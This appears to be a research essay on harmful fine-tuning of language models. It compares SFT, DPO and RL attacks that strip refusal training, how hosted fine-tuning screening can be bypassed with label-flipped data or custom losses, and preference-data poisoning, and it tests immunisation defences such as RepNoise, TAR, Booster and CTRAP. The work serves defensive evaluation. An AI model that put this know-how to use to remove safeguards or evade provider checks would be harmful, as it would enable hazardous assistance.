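None of these formulas has a term for harm. Liu and colleagues stress that the same RL algorithm can teach a model to refuse or to comply, depending on the reward. In DPO, swapping the preferred and rejected responses changes the starting push from $\beta/2$ to $-\beta/2$. In RL, moving the reward of 1 from compliance to refusal changes the expected push from $p(1-p)$ to $-p(1-p)$. RL attacks and RL safety training are therefore both weak when compliance is rare, because there are hardly any compliant samples to reward or penalise.

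## What the attacker supplies and controls in each kind of training

What an attacker has to supply also depends on the training method. Harmful SFT needs harmful prompts with a harmful answer to each. Harmful DPO needs two responses to each prompt and a label marking the harmful one as preferred. Harmful RL needs prompts and a function that scores responses, but no answers, because the model writes its own.

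The table gives the costs of one pass over $N$ prompts, with $G$ rollouts (sampled responses) per prompt in RL.

| Training | What the attacker must have | Cost of one pass | What the host of a fine-tuning service can inspect | What the developer can inspect after releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful SFT | Prompts with harmful answers | $N$ answers to obtain, training on $N$ responses | Prompts and answers before training | Nothing |
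| Harmful DPO | Prompts with ranked pairs of responses | $2N$ responses to obtain, training on $2N$ responses | Prompts, responses and rankings before training | Nothing |
| Harmful RL | Prompts, a scoring function and a model that sometimes complies | $NG$ rollouts, $NG$ scoring calls, training on $NG$ responses | Prompts and scoring function before training, rollouts and scores during it | Nothing |

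### Answers, rankings and scores

Harmful SFT takes little effort when the answers already exist. Feng and colleagues ran an SFT attack and an RL attack using the same 4,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails, a public dataset that also contains answers. Only the SFT attack used the answers, and the attacker didn't have to produce them. If the attacker wanted help with something that takes expert knowledge, correct answers would be harder to get, and someone who already had them would have less need of the model.

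A DPO attacker needs two responses per prompt rather than one, but may not have to write any of them, because public preference datasets already contain ranked pairs. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a documentation page for its training service Tinker, lists three such datasets, including Anthropic's pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. Yi and colleagues showed that swapping the labels in a safety dataset turns it into attack data.

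DPO also takes more computation per prompt than SFT. Computing the probability of a response takes one forward pass through the model, and computing the gradient takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass. If a forward pass uses one unit of computation, SFT uses about three units per response. DPO uses six units for its two responses and two more to run both through the reference model. The total of eight is about 2.7 times what SFT uses, assuming responses of similar length. An attacker who trains on the same data several times can store the reference probabilities the first time, which brings the ratio closer to two.

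Thinking Machines adds that DPO requires a starting model whose own responses resemble the preference data, and suggests a light phase of SFT first. OpenAI's guide to DPO also recommends SFT on some of the preferred responses before DPO. This advice is meant for ordinary customers, but a realistic DPO attacker may also use SFT, so a defender should not assume that an attack will use only one method.

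In RL, the attacker supplies a scoring function instead of answers. Feng and colleagues assume that the attacker scores each answer's harmfulness with DeBERTa-v3, a small classifier already trained on safe and unsafe question-and-answer pairs. This classifier can judge whether an answer is harmful without judging whether it is correct, so training against it mainly rewards willingness to answer, and the attacker relies on the model being trained for the knowledge. To reward correct answers to expert questions, the attacker would need a scorer that could recognise them. This brings back some of the difficulty of supplying correct answers for SFT, although checking an answer is often easier than writing one.

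Feng and colleagues used GRPO with four rollouts per question, so one pass over the 4,000 questions takes 16,000 rollouts and as many scoring calls. They report that fewer than 100 training steps were enough to get past most built-in safety training. If each batch held 32 questions, 100 steps would use 3,200 questions and 12,800 rollouts.

At the scale tested, the extra sampling in RL hardly changes who can afford an attack. On two H200s (Nvidia data-centre processors), the RL runs took 40 minutes for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 50 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter one and 55 minutes for the 8-billion-parameter Ministral, or between 1.3 and 1.8 processor-hours. The SFT attacks, with two passes over the data, took about 30, 45 and 55 minutes respectively on the same hardware.

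Larger models and longer responses would require more compute. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, includes a log from a real job in which responses averaged about 3,400 tokens. One step took around 12 minutes, including just under four minutes of sampling.

An RL attacker also needs a model that already complies with harmful requests some of the time. OpenAI warns its customers that reinforcement fine-tuning cannot improve a model that has a 0% success rate on a task. The undefended models in the experiments by Feng and colleagues met this requirement, since before any attack a moderation model judged between 8% and 22% of their answers to HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, to be unsafe. If a prompt draws a harmful answer 8% of the time, about 28% of groups of four rollouts will contain at least one harmful answer.

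### Open weights and hosted services

Someone who downloads the weights controls everything in the training run, including the data, loss, reward, learning rate, KL penalty and number of steps. They can also change the model's architecture, as in the layer-splitting attack on SpecDef. Only their skill, data and computing budget limit them. The developer cannot see the training or alter the downloaded copy. Feng and colleagues also assume that the attacker understands how the defence works and can adapt the training to it.

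In a hosted service, the customer chooses the data and some of the settings but never receives the weights of a proprietary model. OpenAI's DPO service, for example, lets customers set $\beta$ between 0 and 2. The provider can reject data, stop the run or withhold the result. Feng and colleagues point out that it can also add new protections to the model at any time.

They name three services as possible routes for harmful RL: OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning, Amazon Bedrock and Tinker. OpenAI has since been closing its service. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there, and in July it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create training jobs until 6 January 2027.

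Those customers can still use DPO in late 2026, but reinforcement fine-tuning has probably ended. The guide listed o4-mini as the only model that supported it, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists that model's scheduled shutdown as 23 October 2026. Microsoft (2026) was also offering reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini in April, through its own cloud service.

AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B as supported models. Thinking Machines' Tinker gives customers more choice of training method. Its *Tinker Cookbook* covers SFT, RL and DPO, and its *Docs Outline* says customers may use any differentiable loss function. Smaller hosts also offer preference training, and Fireworks AI publishes a DPO recipe.

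| Service | Method | Models | Access in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | DPO | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Eligible existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement fine-tuning | o4-mini | Model scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Reinforcement fine-tuning | Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B | Open to customers |
| Tinker | SFT, DPO, RL and custom losses | Regularly updated list | Open to customers |

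OpenAI describes two layers of screening. An automated process checks the training and test files before reinforcement fine-tuning starts. After a DPO or reinforcement fine-tuning job finishes, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, violence and self-harm instructions. OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many answers fail in any category. A customer who pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job receives a usable snapshot of the model, which OpenAI also screens.

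AWS promises customers that their training data and custom models stay private and are not used to improve its public models. Customers can score responses with their own code or with a model hosted on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*. They can also use intermediate versions of the trained model, which AWS describes in *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) as a way to help choose the best version. Any safety test would have to cover these intermediate versions as well as the final one.

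Screening the data works best against SFT, where the harmful answers are in the upload. DPO data is harder to screen because a dataset for safety training and one for an attack can contain exactly the same text and differ only in which responses are labelled as preferred. A filter that looks for harmful text will either block both datasets or admit both, so the provider has to check the labels.

An attacker's prompts for harmful RL may also match those of a safety team, and the upload need not contain any harmful answers. The attacker differs from the safety team in the scoring function. If the function is a written instruction to a judge model, the provider can read it, but custom code may be harder to interpret. A provider that runs the whole training process also has the rollouts and their scores, so it could run its own moderation model on the rollouts and check whether harmful responses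 get high scores. Custom losses make this more difficult because the customer may never submit a separate scoring function.

Tests of the finished model, such as OpenAI's 13-category check, apply equally to all three methods, and the provider does not have to work out how the customer produced the harmful behaviour. The tests can miss harmful behaviour outside the categories or below the thresholds.

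This screening does little to protect gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B, because an attacker whom Bedrock turned away could download either model and train it elsewhere. Their developers have to plan for an attacker with full control.

### Poisoning someone else's training

Other research studies poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts part of the training data, but an honest trainer runs the training and chooses the loss, the settings and the rest of the data. In preference training, the attacker can flip the labels on existing pairs or add new pairs.

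Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, ask how many labels an attacker must flip to make DPO produce a chosen target model. They study log-linear models, in which the probability of a response depends on a fixed list of features $\psi(x,y)$ and training changes only the weights on those features:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto e^{\psi(x,y)\cdot\theta}$$

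For a pair of responses, let $\Delta\psi$ be the difference between their features and $z$ the quantity inside the DPO loss $-\log\sigma(z)$. The gradient of the loss is $-\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\Delta\psi$ with the original label and $+\beta\,\sigma(z)\,\Delta\psi$ with the label flipped. Since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, the flip changes the gradient by

$$\beta\,\Delta\psi$$

Flipping a preference pair changes the gradient by an amount that does not depend on $\theta$. The effect is therefore the same throughout training, and the attacker can calculate it for every pair in advance. They then look for a set of pairs to flip whose combined effect cancels the gradient of the honest loss at the target model, so that training settles there.

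This gives a minimum number of flips. Yang and colleagues assume that no feature vector is longer than 1, so no $\Delta\psi$ is longer than 2. If the honest gradient at the target is $g$, the attacker needs at least $\|g\|/(2\beta)$ flips, which is 150 when $\beta = 0.1$ and $\|g\| = 30$. The attacker may be unable to reach this minimum, because the available pairs may not add up to the right vector. Deciding whether any set of flips will work is NP-hard in general (no known algorithm solves every case efficiently). Yang and colleagues give two algorithms for finding sets of flips and test them on synthetic data and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset.

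For attackers who inject data, the number of poisoned pairs has to grow in proportion to the original dataset, according to a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues that Yang and colleagues cite. The results on flips apply only partly to language models, because changing the weights also changes the features. A flip still shifts the gradient by an exact amount, but that amount generally changes as training proceeds.

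The same three researchers, Yang, Xu and Lai, have since described a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). They score each pair by the size of the shift that a flip would cause, $\beta\|\Delta\psi\|$. Given an upper limit $K$ on the number of flips, their Trim-K method removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps every pair but gives the high-scoring ones less weight. They prove limits on how far the result can drift from what DPO would have learned from clean data. Removing pairs loses information even if nobody has attacked the dataset. Most of the analysis is again for log-linear models, with preliminary experiments on small nonlinear ones.

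This kind of robustness is not immunisation, because the defence is part of the training procedure and protects only a trainer who chooses to use it. An attacker who runs the training can use ordinary DPO instead.

Trim-K would not stop an attacker even if they used it. The score ignores which response the label prefers, so Trim-K removes the same pairs from a safety dataset and from a copy with every label reversed. Training on the rest of the reversed copy would still push the model towards compliance. Robust DPO aims to recover whatever preferences are in the clean data, whereas immunisation has to make some preferences hard to learn even when every label is what the trainer intended. Immunisation might help against poisoning, though, since an honest trainer who starts from a resistant model should be less likely to produce a harmful one from poisoned data.

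RL can be poisoned in a similar way when several parties generate the rollouts. Suppose the reward depends only on the final answer to a maths problem, and one contributor submits a correct solution with unwanted text in the middle. If the other responses in the group are wrong, this one has a large advantage, and GRPO reinforces the unwanted text along with the solution. An honest trainer can try to catch this by scoring the whole response or by checking whether the current model would plausibly have written it. As with flipped labels, these checks cannot stop an attacker who controls the training run.

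### Attackers outside the threat model

The threat model in immunisation research covers harmful training, so it excludes attackers who change an open model's weights or internal computations without training it. Like the original framework by Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, it also excludes anyone able to train a comparable model from scratch.

Feng and colleagues also exclude attackers who start from a base model, which has not yet had instruction or safety training, and do all the later training themselves. They argue that this would take a large amount of harmful data and substantial computing power. The exclusion is reasonable if the developer releases only the immunised model. But many developers also publish the base model, which has no safety training for an attacker to remove. Some of the "uncensored" models that Rosati, Wehner and colleagues found on Hugging Face began from base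 models. Immunising only the chat version would not have prevented them, so a developer who claims to have immunised a model needs to consider every version of the weights that it releases.

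## Why resistance to supervised fine-tuning need not carry over

An attacker who controls the training run can choose SFT, DPO or RL, but researchers built most immunisation methods with SFT in mind. The case for testing each kind of training separately has three premises:

1. Existing defences obstruct the particular weight changes that come from training on harmful answers.
2. DPO and RL learn from different data and change the weights differently.
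3. Obstructing one set of weight changes does not guarantee obstructing another.

If the premises are true, a defence that works against SFT may or may not work against DPO or RL. It could still work if it removes something that every attacker needs, such as the dangerous knowledge itself, because the training method would then hardly matter.

Feng and colleagues argue that RL attacks are harder to simulate than SFT attacks. SFT trains the model towards fixed answers, so a defender can run the attack in advance and train the model against it. The course of an RL attack depends on which responses the model happens to write and how they score.

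### How far the updates differ

Suppose an RL attacker rewards compliance with 1 and refusal with 0. Let $C$ be the set of all responses that count as compliance, and $p$ their combined probability. The plain policy gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \nabla_\theta p = p\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\; y\in C}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The average on the right is the update SFT would make if it trained on the model's own compliant answers. The first RL step therefore points in the same direction as SFT on those answers, but is scaled down by a factor of $p$. SFT on a public dataset points in a different direction only because the dataset's answers differ from the model's own.

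DPO also overlaps with SFT. One part of its first update is the SFT update for the preferred response, scaled by $\beta/2$, and the other part lowers the probability of the refusal.

In the earlier example with only two possible responses, resistance to SFT would carry over completely. A single score $z$ determines the probability of compliance, so every method's update is a multiple of $\nabla_\theta z$. A defender who made $\nabla_\theta z$ a thousand times smaller would slow SFT, DPO and RL by the same factor.

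This stops being true once the model can comply in more than one way. Suppose it refuses with probability 0.98 (response $R$), complies in the wording of the attacker's dataset with probability 0.01 ($A$), and complies in a wording of its own with probability 0.01 ($B$). Suppose also that the defence has made $\nabla_\theta\log\pi(A)$ exactly zero at the released weights, so that SFT on $A$ changes nothing. Because the probabilities always sum to one,

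$$0.98\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(R) + 0.01\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(A) + 0.01\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(B) = 0$$

With the middle term gone, lowering the log-probability of refusal is the same as raising the log-probability of $B$: $-\nabla_\theta\log\pi(R) \approx 0.0102\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(B)$. An RL attacker gets an update of $0.01\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(B)$. A DPO attacker who marks $A$ as preferred to $R$, with $\beta = 0.1$, gets about $0.0005\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(B)$. Both updates train the model to comply in wording $B$, even though the defence blocks SFT on $A$ entirely and the DPO data does not contain wording $B$.

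A real defender trains on thousands of harmful answers and may well obstruct both $A$ and $B$. Whether that happens depends largely on how well the defence generalises to the model's own answers, which it has not seen. A defender could test part of this without running RL, by collecting compliant answers from an undefended copy of the model and using them in an SFT attack. It would be a bad sign for RL if the defence failed, but a success would cover only the start of an RL run, because the attacker keeps sampling from a model that is changing, and GRPO and Adam also rescale the updates.

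Comparisons of trained models suggest that the differences persist. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, models trained with RL stayed closer to the starting model than those trained with SFT. In attacks by Feng and colleagues, harmful SFT usually damaged general ability more than harmful RL did. However, both comparisons are of the models' outputs, not of how their weights changed.

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) compared weights only for SFT, measuring the distance between each layer of a model and the same layer of a copy that harmful SFT had corrupted. Repeating this measurement after DPO and RL attacks, and also measuring the angle between the weight changes, would show directly how far the updates overlap. A small overlap would not prove that a defence fails against DPO or RL, because the same defence can block attacks that change the weights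 in different ways.

### What each defence obstructs

The first premise is easiest to check by looking at what the defender simulates while preparing the model.

| Defence | What the defender simulates | Loss used in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | No attack, but the defender raises the loss that an attacker would lower | SFT loss on harmful answers |
| Vaccine | A shift in the model's internal activations | SFT loss on refusals |
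| Booster | One step of harmful training | SFT loss on harmful answers |
| TAR | 64 steps of harmful training | SFT loss on harmful text |
| CTRAP and SEAM | Harmful training that ends in collapse | SFT loss on harmful answers |

**RepNoise** acts on representations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes from a text. Rosati and colleagues minimise a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + a\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - b\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

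The stability term is the ordinary loss on harmless text. The ascent term is the SFT loss on harmful answers, which the defender increases because the term has a minus sign. The noise term measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random Gaussian noise. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the balance among the terms.

RepNoise's resistance to SFT attacks comes mostly from its noise term. Without that term, the defence mainly changed the last layers, and an SFT attack with 10,000 examples brought the model's harmfulness score (on a scale from 0 to 1) to 0.70, compared with 0.74 for an undefended model. Including the term reduced the score to 0.12. When the researchers kept roughly the first ten layers fixed while applying RepNoise, the score rose to 0.73, so the defence has to change the early layers too.

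The theory behind RepNoise is partly independent of the attacker's objective. Write $X$ for a harmful input, $Z$ for its representation, $Y$ for the output and $I$ for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The data processing inequality gives

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z)$$

The output cannot contain more information about the input than the representation does. If $I(X;Z)$ were zero, the model could not distinguish one harmful request from another and could not answer any of them until training rebuilt the missing representations.

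But the argument for resistance assumes an attacker who trains with the SFT loss. Rosati and colleagues estimate how likely training is to get from the released weights to harmful ones, and the estimate depends on the attacker's loss at the start and end of training and on its gradients in between. A DPO or RL attacker has a different loss, with different gradients and a different end point.

RepNoise should therefore hold against all three methods if it removes the information completely. If the removal is partial, some resistance should carry over to DPO, because the term for the preferred response is an SFT update. Less should carry over to RL, because the model may comply in wordings unlike those in the defender's data. Rosati and colleagues studied only SFT attacks and call harmful RL, in which they include "reverse DPO", a critical topic for future research.

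**Vaccine** fits the first premise less well. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, describe how it works before combining it with Booster. The defender takes a harmful prompt with a refusal and computes the gradient $g_l$ of the refusal loss with respect to the output $h_l$ of the attention module in layer $l$. The defender then shifts that output by a fixed distance $\rho$ in the direction that most increases the loss:

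$$\tilde h_l = h_l + \rho\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}$$

Vaccine trains the model to refuse despite disturbance to its internal state. The defender uses no harmful answers and simulates no attacker. The trained model can tolerate a certain amount of this disturbance, whichever training method causes it.

Vaccine should therefore delay DPO and RL as well as SFT, but only until the attack moves the activations further than the model learned to tolerate. An attacker with the weights can keep training until that happens. When Rosati and colleagues tested Vaccine against SFT, training on 10,000 harmful examples left the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one. RL tends to stay near the starting model, which might keep the activations within the tolerated range for longer. But RL might equally find a small shift that makes the model comply and that Vaccine did not cover, since the defender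 trains only on the direction that looks worst for each example.

**Booster** matches the premise most literally. Let $h(\theta)$ now be the SFT loss on a batch of harmful answers. The defender takes one simulated step of size $\epsilon$ that lowers this loss, and penalises the size of the drop:

$$h(\theta) - h\Big(\theta - \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\|\nabla h(\theta)\|}\Big) \approx \epsilon\,\|\nabla h(\theta)\|$$

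If the gradient has length 2 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the simulated step lowers the harmful loss by about 0.2. If the length were 0.5, the drop would be only about 0.05. To make the drop smaller, the defender computes the harmful gradient before and after the simulated step and adds the difference, times a constant $\lambda$, to the gradient of the refusal loss.

Booster thus makes the harmful SFT loss nearly flat around the released weights. This should weaken the preferred half of a DPO update if the attacker's answers resemble the defender's, and it should weaken RL to the extent that the model's own compliant answers resemble them too. The three-response example shows what can happen when the answers differ. The SFT gradient was exactly zero, the best result Booster could achieve on $A$, but DPO and RL still moved the model towards $B$.

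**TAR** simulates a longer attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, use meta-learning, in which one training process runs inside another. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model for 64 steps. In the outer loop, the defender measures how safe the attacked model is and adjusts the original weights to make the result safer:

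$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$, is low when the attacked model is safe. The second is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities.

The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues simply tried to raise the attacker's loss, it rose sharply in the first few simulated steps and then fell back. Maximising entropy, which spreads the model's probability over as many next tokens as possible, worked better. In one test of a model protected this way against hazardous biology, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 throughout 1,000 steps of SFT, many more steps than the simulated attacks used. A loss of 7 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.0009 for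 each correct token.

The version of TAR that protects refusals uses the DPO loss as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$, but its simulated attacker uses SFT on harmful responses. The defender uses the DPO loss only to check whether the model prefers refusals after the attack. This check is relevant to DPO attacks because a DPO attacker tries to reverse the same preference. However, the model has learned to keep this preference under SFT, and a DPO update also pushes directly against refusals.

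The simulated attack in the formula need not be SFT. Tamirisa and colleagues focus on SFT because it lets the defender take a shortcut, treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applying the gradient from the attacked model directly to the original. A DPO attacker would be fairly easy to add, since the data are fixed in advance, but an RL attacker would need fresh rollouts at every inner step. TAR's biology defence runs 750 outer steps of 64 inner steps each, or 48,000 inner steps. The defender would have to generate about 6.1 million rollouts at the 128 per step that Feng and colleagues used, compared with 12,800 for a 100-step attack.

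One of TAR's experiments suggests that the defence depends heavily on which attacks the defender simulates. Tamirisa and colleagues trained one version after leaving out a simulated attacker that switches from harmless text to hazardous biology, or back, during its run. After the full set of test attacks, this version averaged 50.2% on hazardous biology questions, compared with 31.3% for the version trained with that attacker. After an attack of the omitted type, the scores were 63.9% and 24.7%, where guessing would give 25%. All these attackers used the same SFT loss, and changing the order of the data was enough to get past the defence. Changing the loss seems likely to be a bigger departure from the simulated attacks, though TAR did generalise to longer runs, unseen data and other optimisers.

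The biology version might still resist RL, because a model that spreads its probability almost evenly over more than 128,000 tokens will hardly ever write a correct passage for the attacker to reward. The refusal version has less resistance to carry over. After SFT attacks, its average rate of harmful compliance was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary safety-trained model.

CTRAP and SEAM are meant to make harmful training damage the model so badly that it is of no use to the attacker. Feng and colleagues describe CTRAP as building in a collapse that develops as harmful training proceeds, and SEAM as training the model with a self-destructive loss that accounts for the curvature of the loss.

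The effect of such a trap depends on the direction of training. Let $G$ be the loss on ordinary tasks. A small change $d$ in the weights changes $G$ by about $\nabla G\cdot d$, and the defender wants this to be large when $d$ is a harmful update. Suppose $G$ has a slope of 5 along the direction of harmful SFT and is flat in every perpendicular direction. Along an attack at 30° to the SFT direction, the slope is $5\cos 30° \approx 4.3$, so the attack damages performance on ordinary tasks nearly as much. At 85°, the slope is only 0.4.

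Feng and colleagues describe such a trap as lying along the optimisation trajectory, and these defences simulate the trajectory of SFT. DPO should trigger the trap fairly often, because part of its update is an SFT update. RL might avoid it if training on the model's own compliant answers takes optimisation in another direction.

### The attacks in the tests

Tests against varied attackers could make up for a narrow simulation, but published tests seldom vary the training objective. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biology version of TAR against 28 attackers, all of which used SFT. The attackers differed in their data, learning rate and its schedule, optimiser, batch size, and whether they trained all the weights or a small added set. Two ran for 5,000 steps and the rest for 1,000.

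The five attackers in the refusal experiment also used supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Their dataset is called Toxic-DPO, but they trained directly on its compliant responses. It contains 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge the focus on SFT as a limitation and ask for more varied tests.

Two years later, Akram and colleagues again used only SFT when they combined Vaccine and Booster. They applied both defences while training Llama-2-7B on 5,000 refusals, then attacked the model with a single pass over 500 harmful question-and-answer pairs. Their paper mentions DPO and RL only as methods of safety training. The evaluation was also too small to support firm conclusions about SFT. With ten test prompts and no fixed random seed, the combined defence kept 20% of its refusals in one run and 40% in a repeat.

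This choice of objective is narrow partly because the original framework covered only SFT. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends that researchers vary the learning rate and the amount of data. But it also recommends adaptive attacks, such as using Newton's method against a defence whose guarantee assumes that the attacker follows gradients. Changing the loss is a more ordinary way to break an assumption than changing the optimisation method.

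### If the harmful knowledge is gone

The argument for separate tests is much weaker if a defence really removes the knowledge the attacker wants. An RL attacker relies on the model to produce the answers, and an SFT or DPO attacker who has to supply all the missing knowledge gains little from the model.

This objection could defend RepNoise, the biology version of TAR, and the pre-training data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes RepNoise in these terms, as a shift from keeping outputs safe to eliminating the information that harmful tasks require. The objection applies best to specialised knowledge. Writing a threatening message requires only ordinary knowledge of language and people, which a developer cannot remove without ruining the model.

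The evidence that RepNoise removes information comes largely from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something from a model's representations. Rosati and colleagues took 15,000 questions and answers, half of them harmful, and trained a linear probe to tell harmful from harmless. The probe was less accurate on the RepNoise model than on the original, and an SFT attack did not restore its accuracy.

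This is some evidence of removal, but the probe only detects whether a model's representations distinguish harmful text from harmless text. A model could lose much of that distinction and still contain the information needed to synthesise a toxin. Removal was also incomplete, since harmful and harmless examples remained separable along one of the two main directions in the last layer. Rosati and colleagues report that SFT with higher learning rates and more data can still defeat RepNoise.

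RL is a better test than SFT of whether a defence has removed dangerous knowledge. After an SFT attack, a correct answer to a dangerous question may come from the attack data, whereas an RL attack that rewards only willingness to answer gives the model no facts. The tester can then ask expert questions not used in the training. If the model answers freely but scores no better than chance, the knowledge is probably gone. If its score returns to that of an attacked but undefended model, the defence had only hidden the knowledge.

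Feng and colleagues ran nearly this experiment on RepNoise, and accuracy on hazardous questions rose sharply in all three models. They used RepNoise's default settings, but its inventors say it is sensitive to these settings, so tuning them might improve the results. They did not test TAR.

### If any attack triggers the collapse

Supporters of CTRAP and SEAM could reply that a trap can work whatever loss the attacker uses, as long as every successful attack has to make the change that triggers it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* gives some reason to think such a change exists, since it concludes from earlier work that safety training relies on small, localised structures in a model's representations. If refusals depend on one such structure, then SFT, DPO and RL all have to disable it, and their updates may overlap in the part that would trigger the trap.

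The same fact could also help the attacker, because a small structure may take only a small change to disable. RL might make that change without changing the model enough to trigger a collapse.

One could settle this by attacking the same defended model with all three methods and comparing general ability at equal levels of harmfulness. If ability falls by a similar amount each time, the trap responds to the loss of safety itself. If an RL attacker reaches the same harmfulness with a model that still works, the trap responds only to SFT. The comparison also needs an undefended model, because harmful SFT can damage general ability even without a trap, and a tester might otherwise attribute that damage to the defence.

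In experiments by Feng and colleagues, RL made models protected by CTRAP and SEAM much more harmful, and the models also answered a larger number of hazardous questions correctly. This is evidence against the idea that the traps work regardless of the training loss.

### If the model never complies

RL cannot reinforce a response that the model never writes, so a defence designed for SFT might also stop RL if it makes compliance rare enough. Feng and colleagues prove a related bound on the size of the policy gradient, which is at most a constant times the square root of the model's entropy.

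This could save any method in the table that lowers compliance far enough, and several lower it considerably. Before any attack, the undefended 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 13.75% of the HarmBench requests. The figure was 3% with RepNoise and 0.25%, or one request in 400, with Booster or CTRAP.

Even one harmful response in 400 may be too many. If each rollout had a 0.25% chance of being harmful, about 1% of groups of four would contain at least one harmful response. An attacker who trained for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step, would see about 32 such groups, and each would make the next one more likely. To expect fewer than one harmful response across all 12,800 rollouts, the defender would need a rate below 0.008%. A benchmark of 400 requests, each asked once, cannot measure a rate that low. Compliance is also uneven in practice, and a few prompts that the model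 answers often would give the attacker harmful responses to reinforce at the start of training.

A tester can check this by recording whether any response in the early steps of an attack scores higher than the others in its group.

If none of the model's own responses comply, the attacker can still start with a little SFT, so the objection holds only if the defence also resists SFT well enough to prevent that first step. A lack of compliant responses from the model does not protect it against DPO, because the attacker supplies them.

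## Experiments with harmful reinforcement learning on undefended and defended models

Testers need to know what an attack does to an ordinary safety-trained model before they can tell whether a defence has helped against it. Feng and colleagues ran harmful RL and harmful SFT on three such models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B. Both attacks used harmful questions from BeaverTails and took similar amounts of time on the same two processors. The RL attack used GRPO at one learning rate, while the SFT attack used three because a low rate may leave the safety training in place and a high rate may damage the whole model.

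The researchers tested the resulting models on HarmBench and StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. The harmful score is the percentage of answers that a moderation model, BeaverDam-7B, labels unsafe. GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, was one measure of ordinary ability, and a new test called WMDP-evil measured hazardous knowledge.

| Attack on Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench, harmful | StrongREJECT, harmful | GSM8K, correct | WMDP-evil, correct |
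|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.75% | 5.75% | 89.40% | 14.96% |
| SFT, lowest rate | 22.75% | 30.03% | 87.60% | 30.35% |
| SFT, middle rate | 38.25% | 65.50% | 33.20% | 52.08% |
| SFT, highest rate | 44.00% | 68.05% | 49.40% | 11.80% |
| RL (GRPO) | 45.00% | 78.59% | 89.20% | 65.34% |

At the lowest rate, SFT hardly affected the model's maths but removed only part of its safety training. At the middle rate, it made the model much more harmful and cut its GSM8K score by more than half. The RL model was both more harmful and better at maths than any of the SFT models.

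WMDP-evil is based on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. Most WMDP questions are worded neutrally, as a student might ask them. Feng and colleagues had another language model rewrite each question to give the asker an obviously harmful purpose without changing the correct answer. They kept only the rewritten questions that OpenAI's moderation service flagged. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the unattacked model's 14.96% presumably reflects refusals.

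A model can therefore improve on WMDP-evil just by becoming willing to answer. The RL attack gave the model no facts, so its score of 65.34% must come almost entirely from knowledge it already had. By contrast, the model trained with SFT at the highest rate complied with many harmful requests but got only 11.80% of the hazardous questions right, probably because training had damaged its ability to answer them.

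Feng and colleagues also had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, rate how much each answer would help someone carry out the request, from 0 for a refusal to 10. On HarmBench the RL model averaged 9.00, compared with 6.98 for SFT at the highest rate, although their harmful scores were almost equal. If 55% of the RL model's answers had been refusals, its average rating could not have been above 4.5, so the moderation model must be failing to flag many answers that Llama rated as useful to an attacker. The harmful score is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model complies.

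RL also produced the highest harmful scores on the other two models, but SFT did not always lower their maths scores. At the lowest rate, SFT raised Ministral-8B's harmful score on StrongREJECT from 20.13% to 69.01%, while its GSM8K score rose from 73.00% to 74.20%. RL still gave the attacker higher harmful scores, with 83.71% on StrongREJECT and 50.14% on WMDP-evil, compared with 69.01% and 29.76% for SFT.

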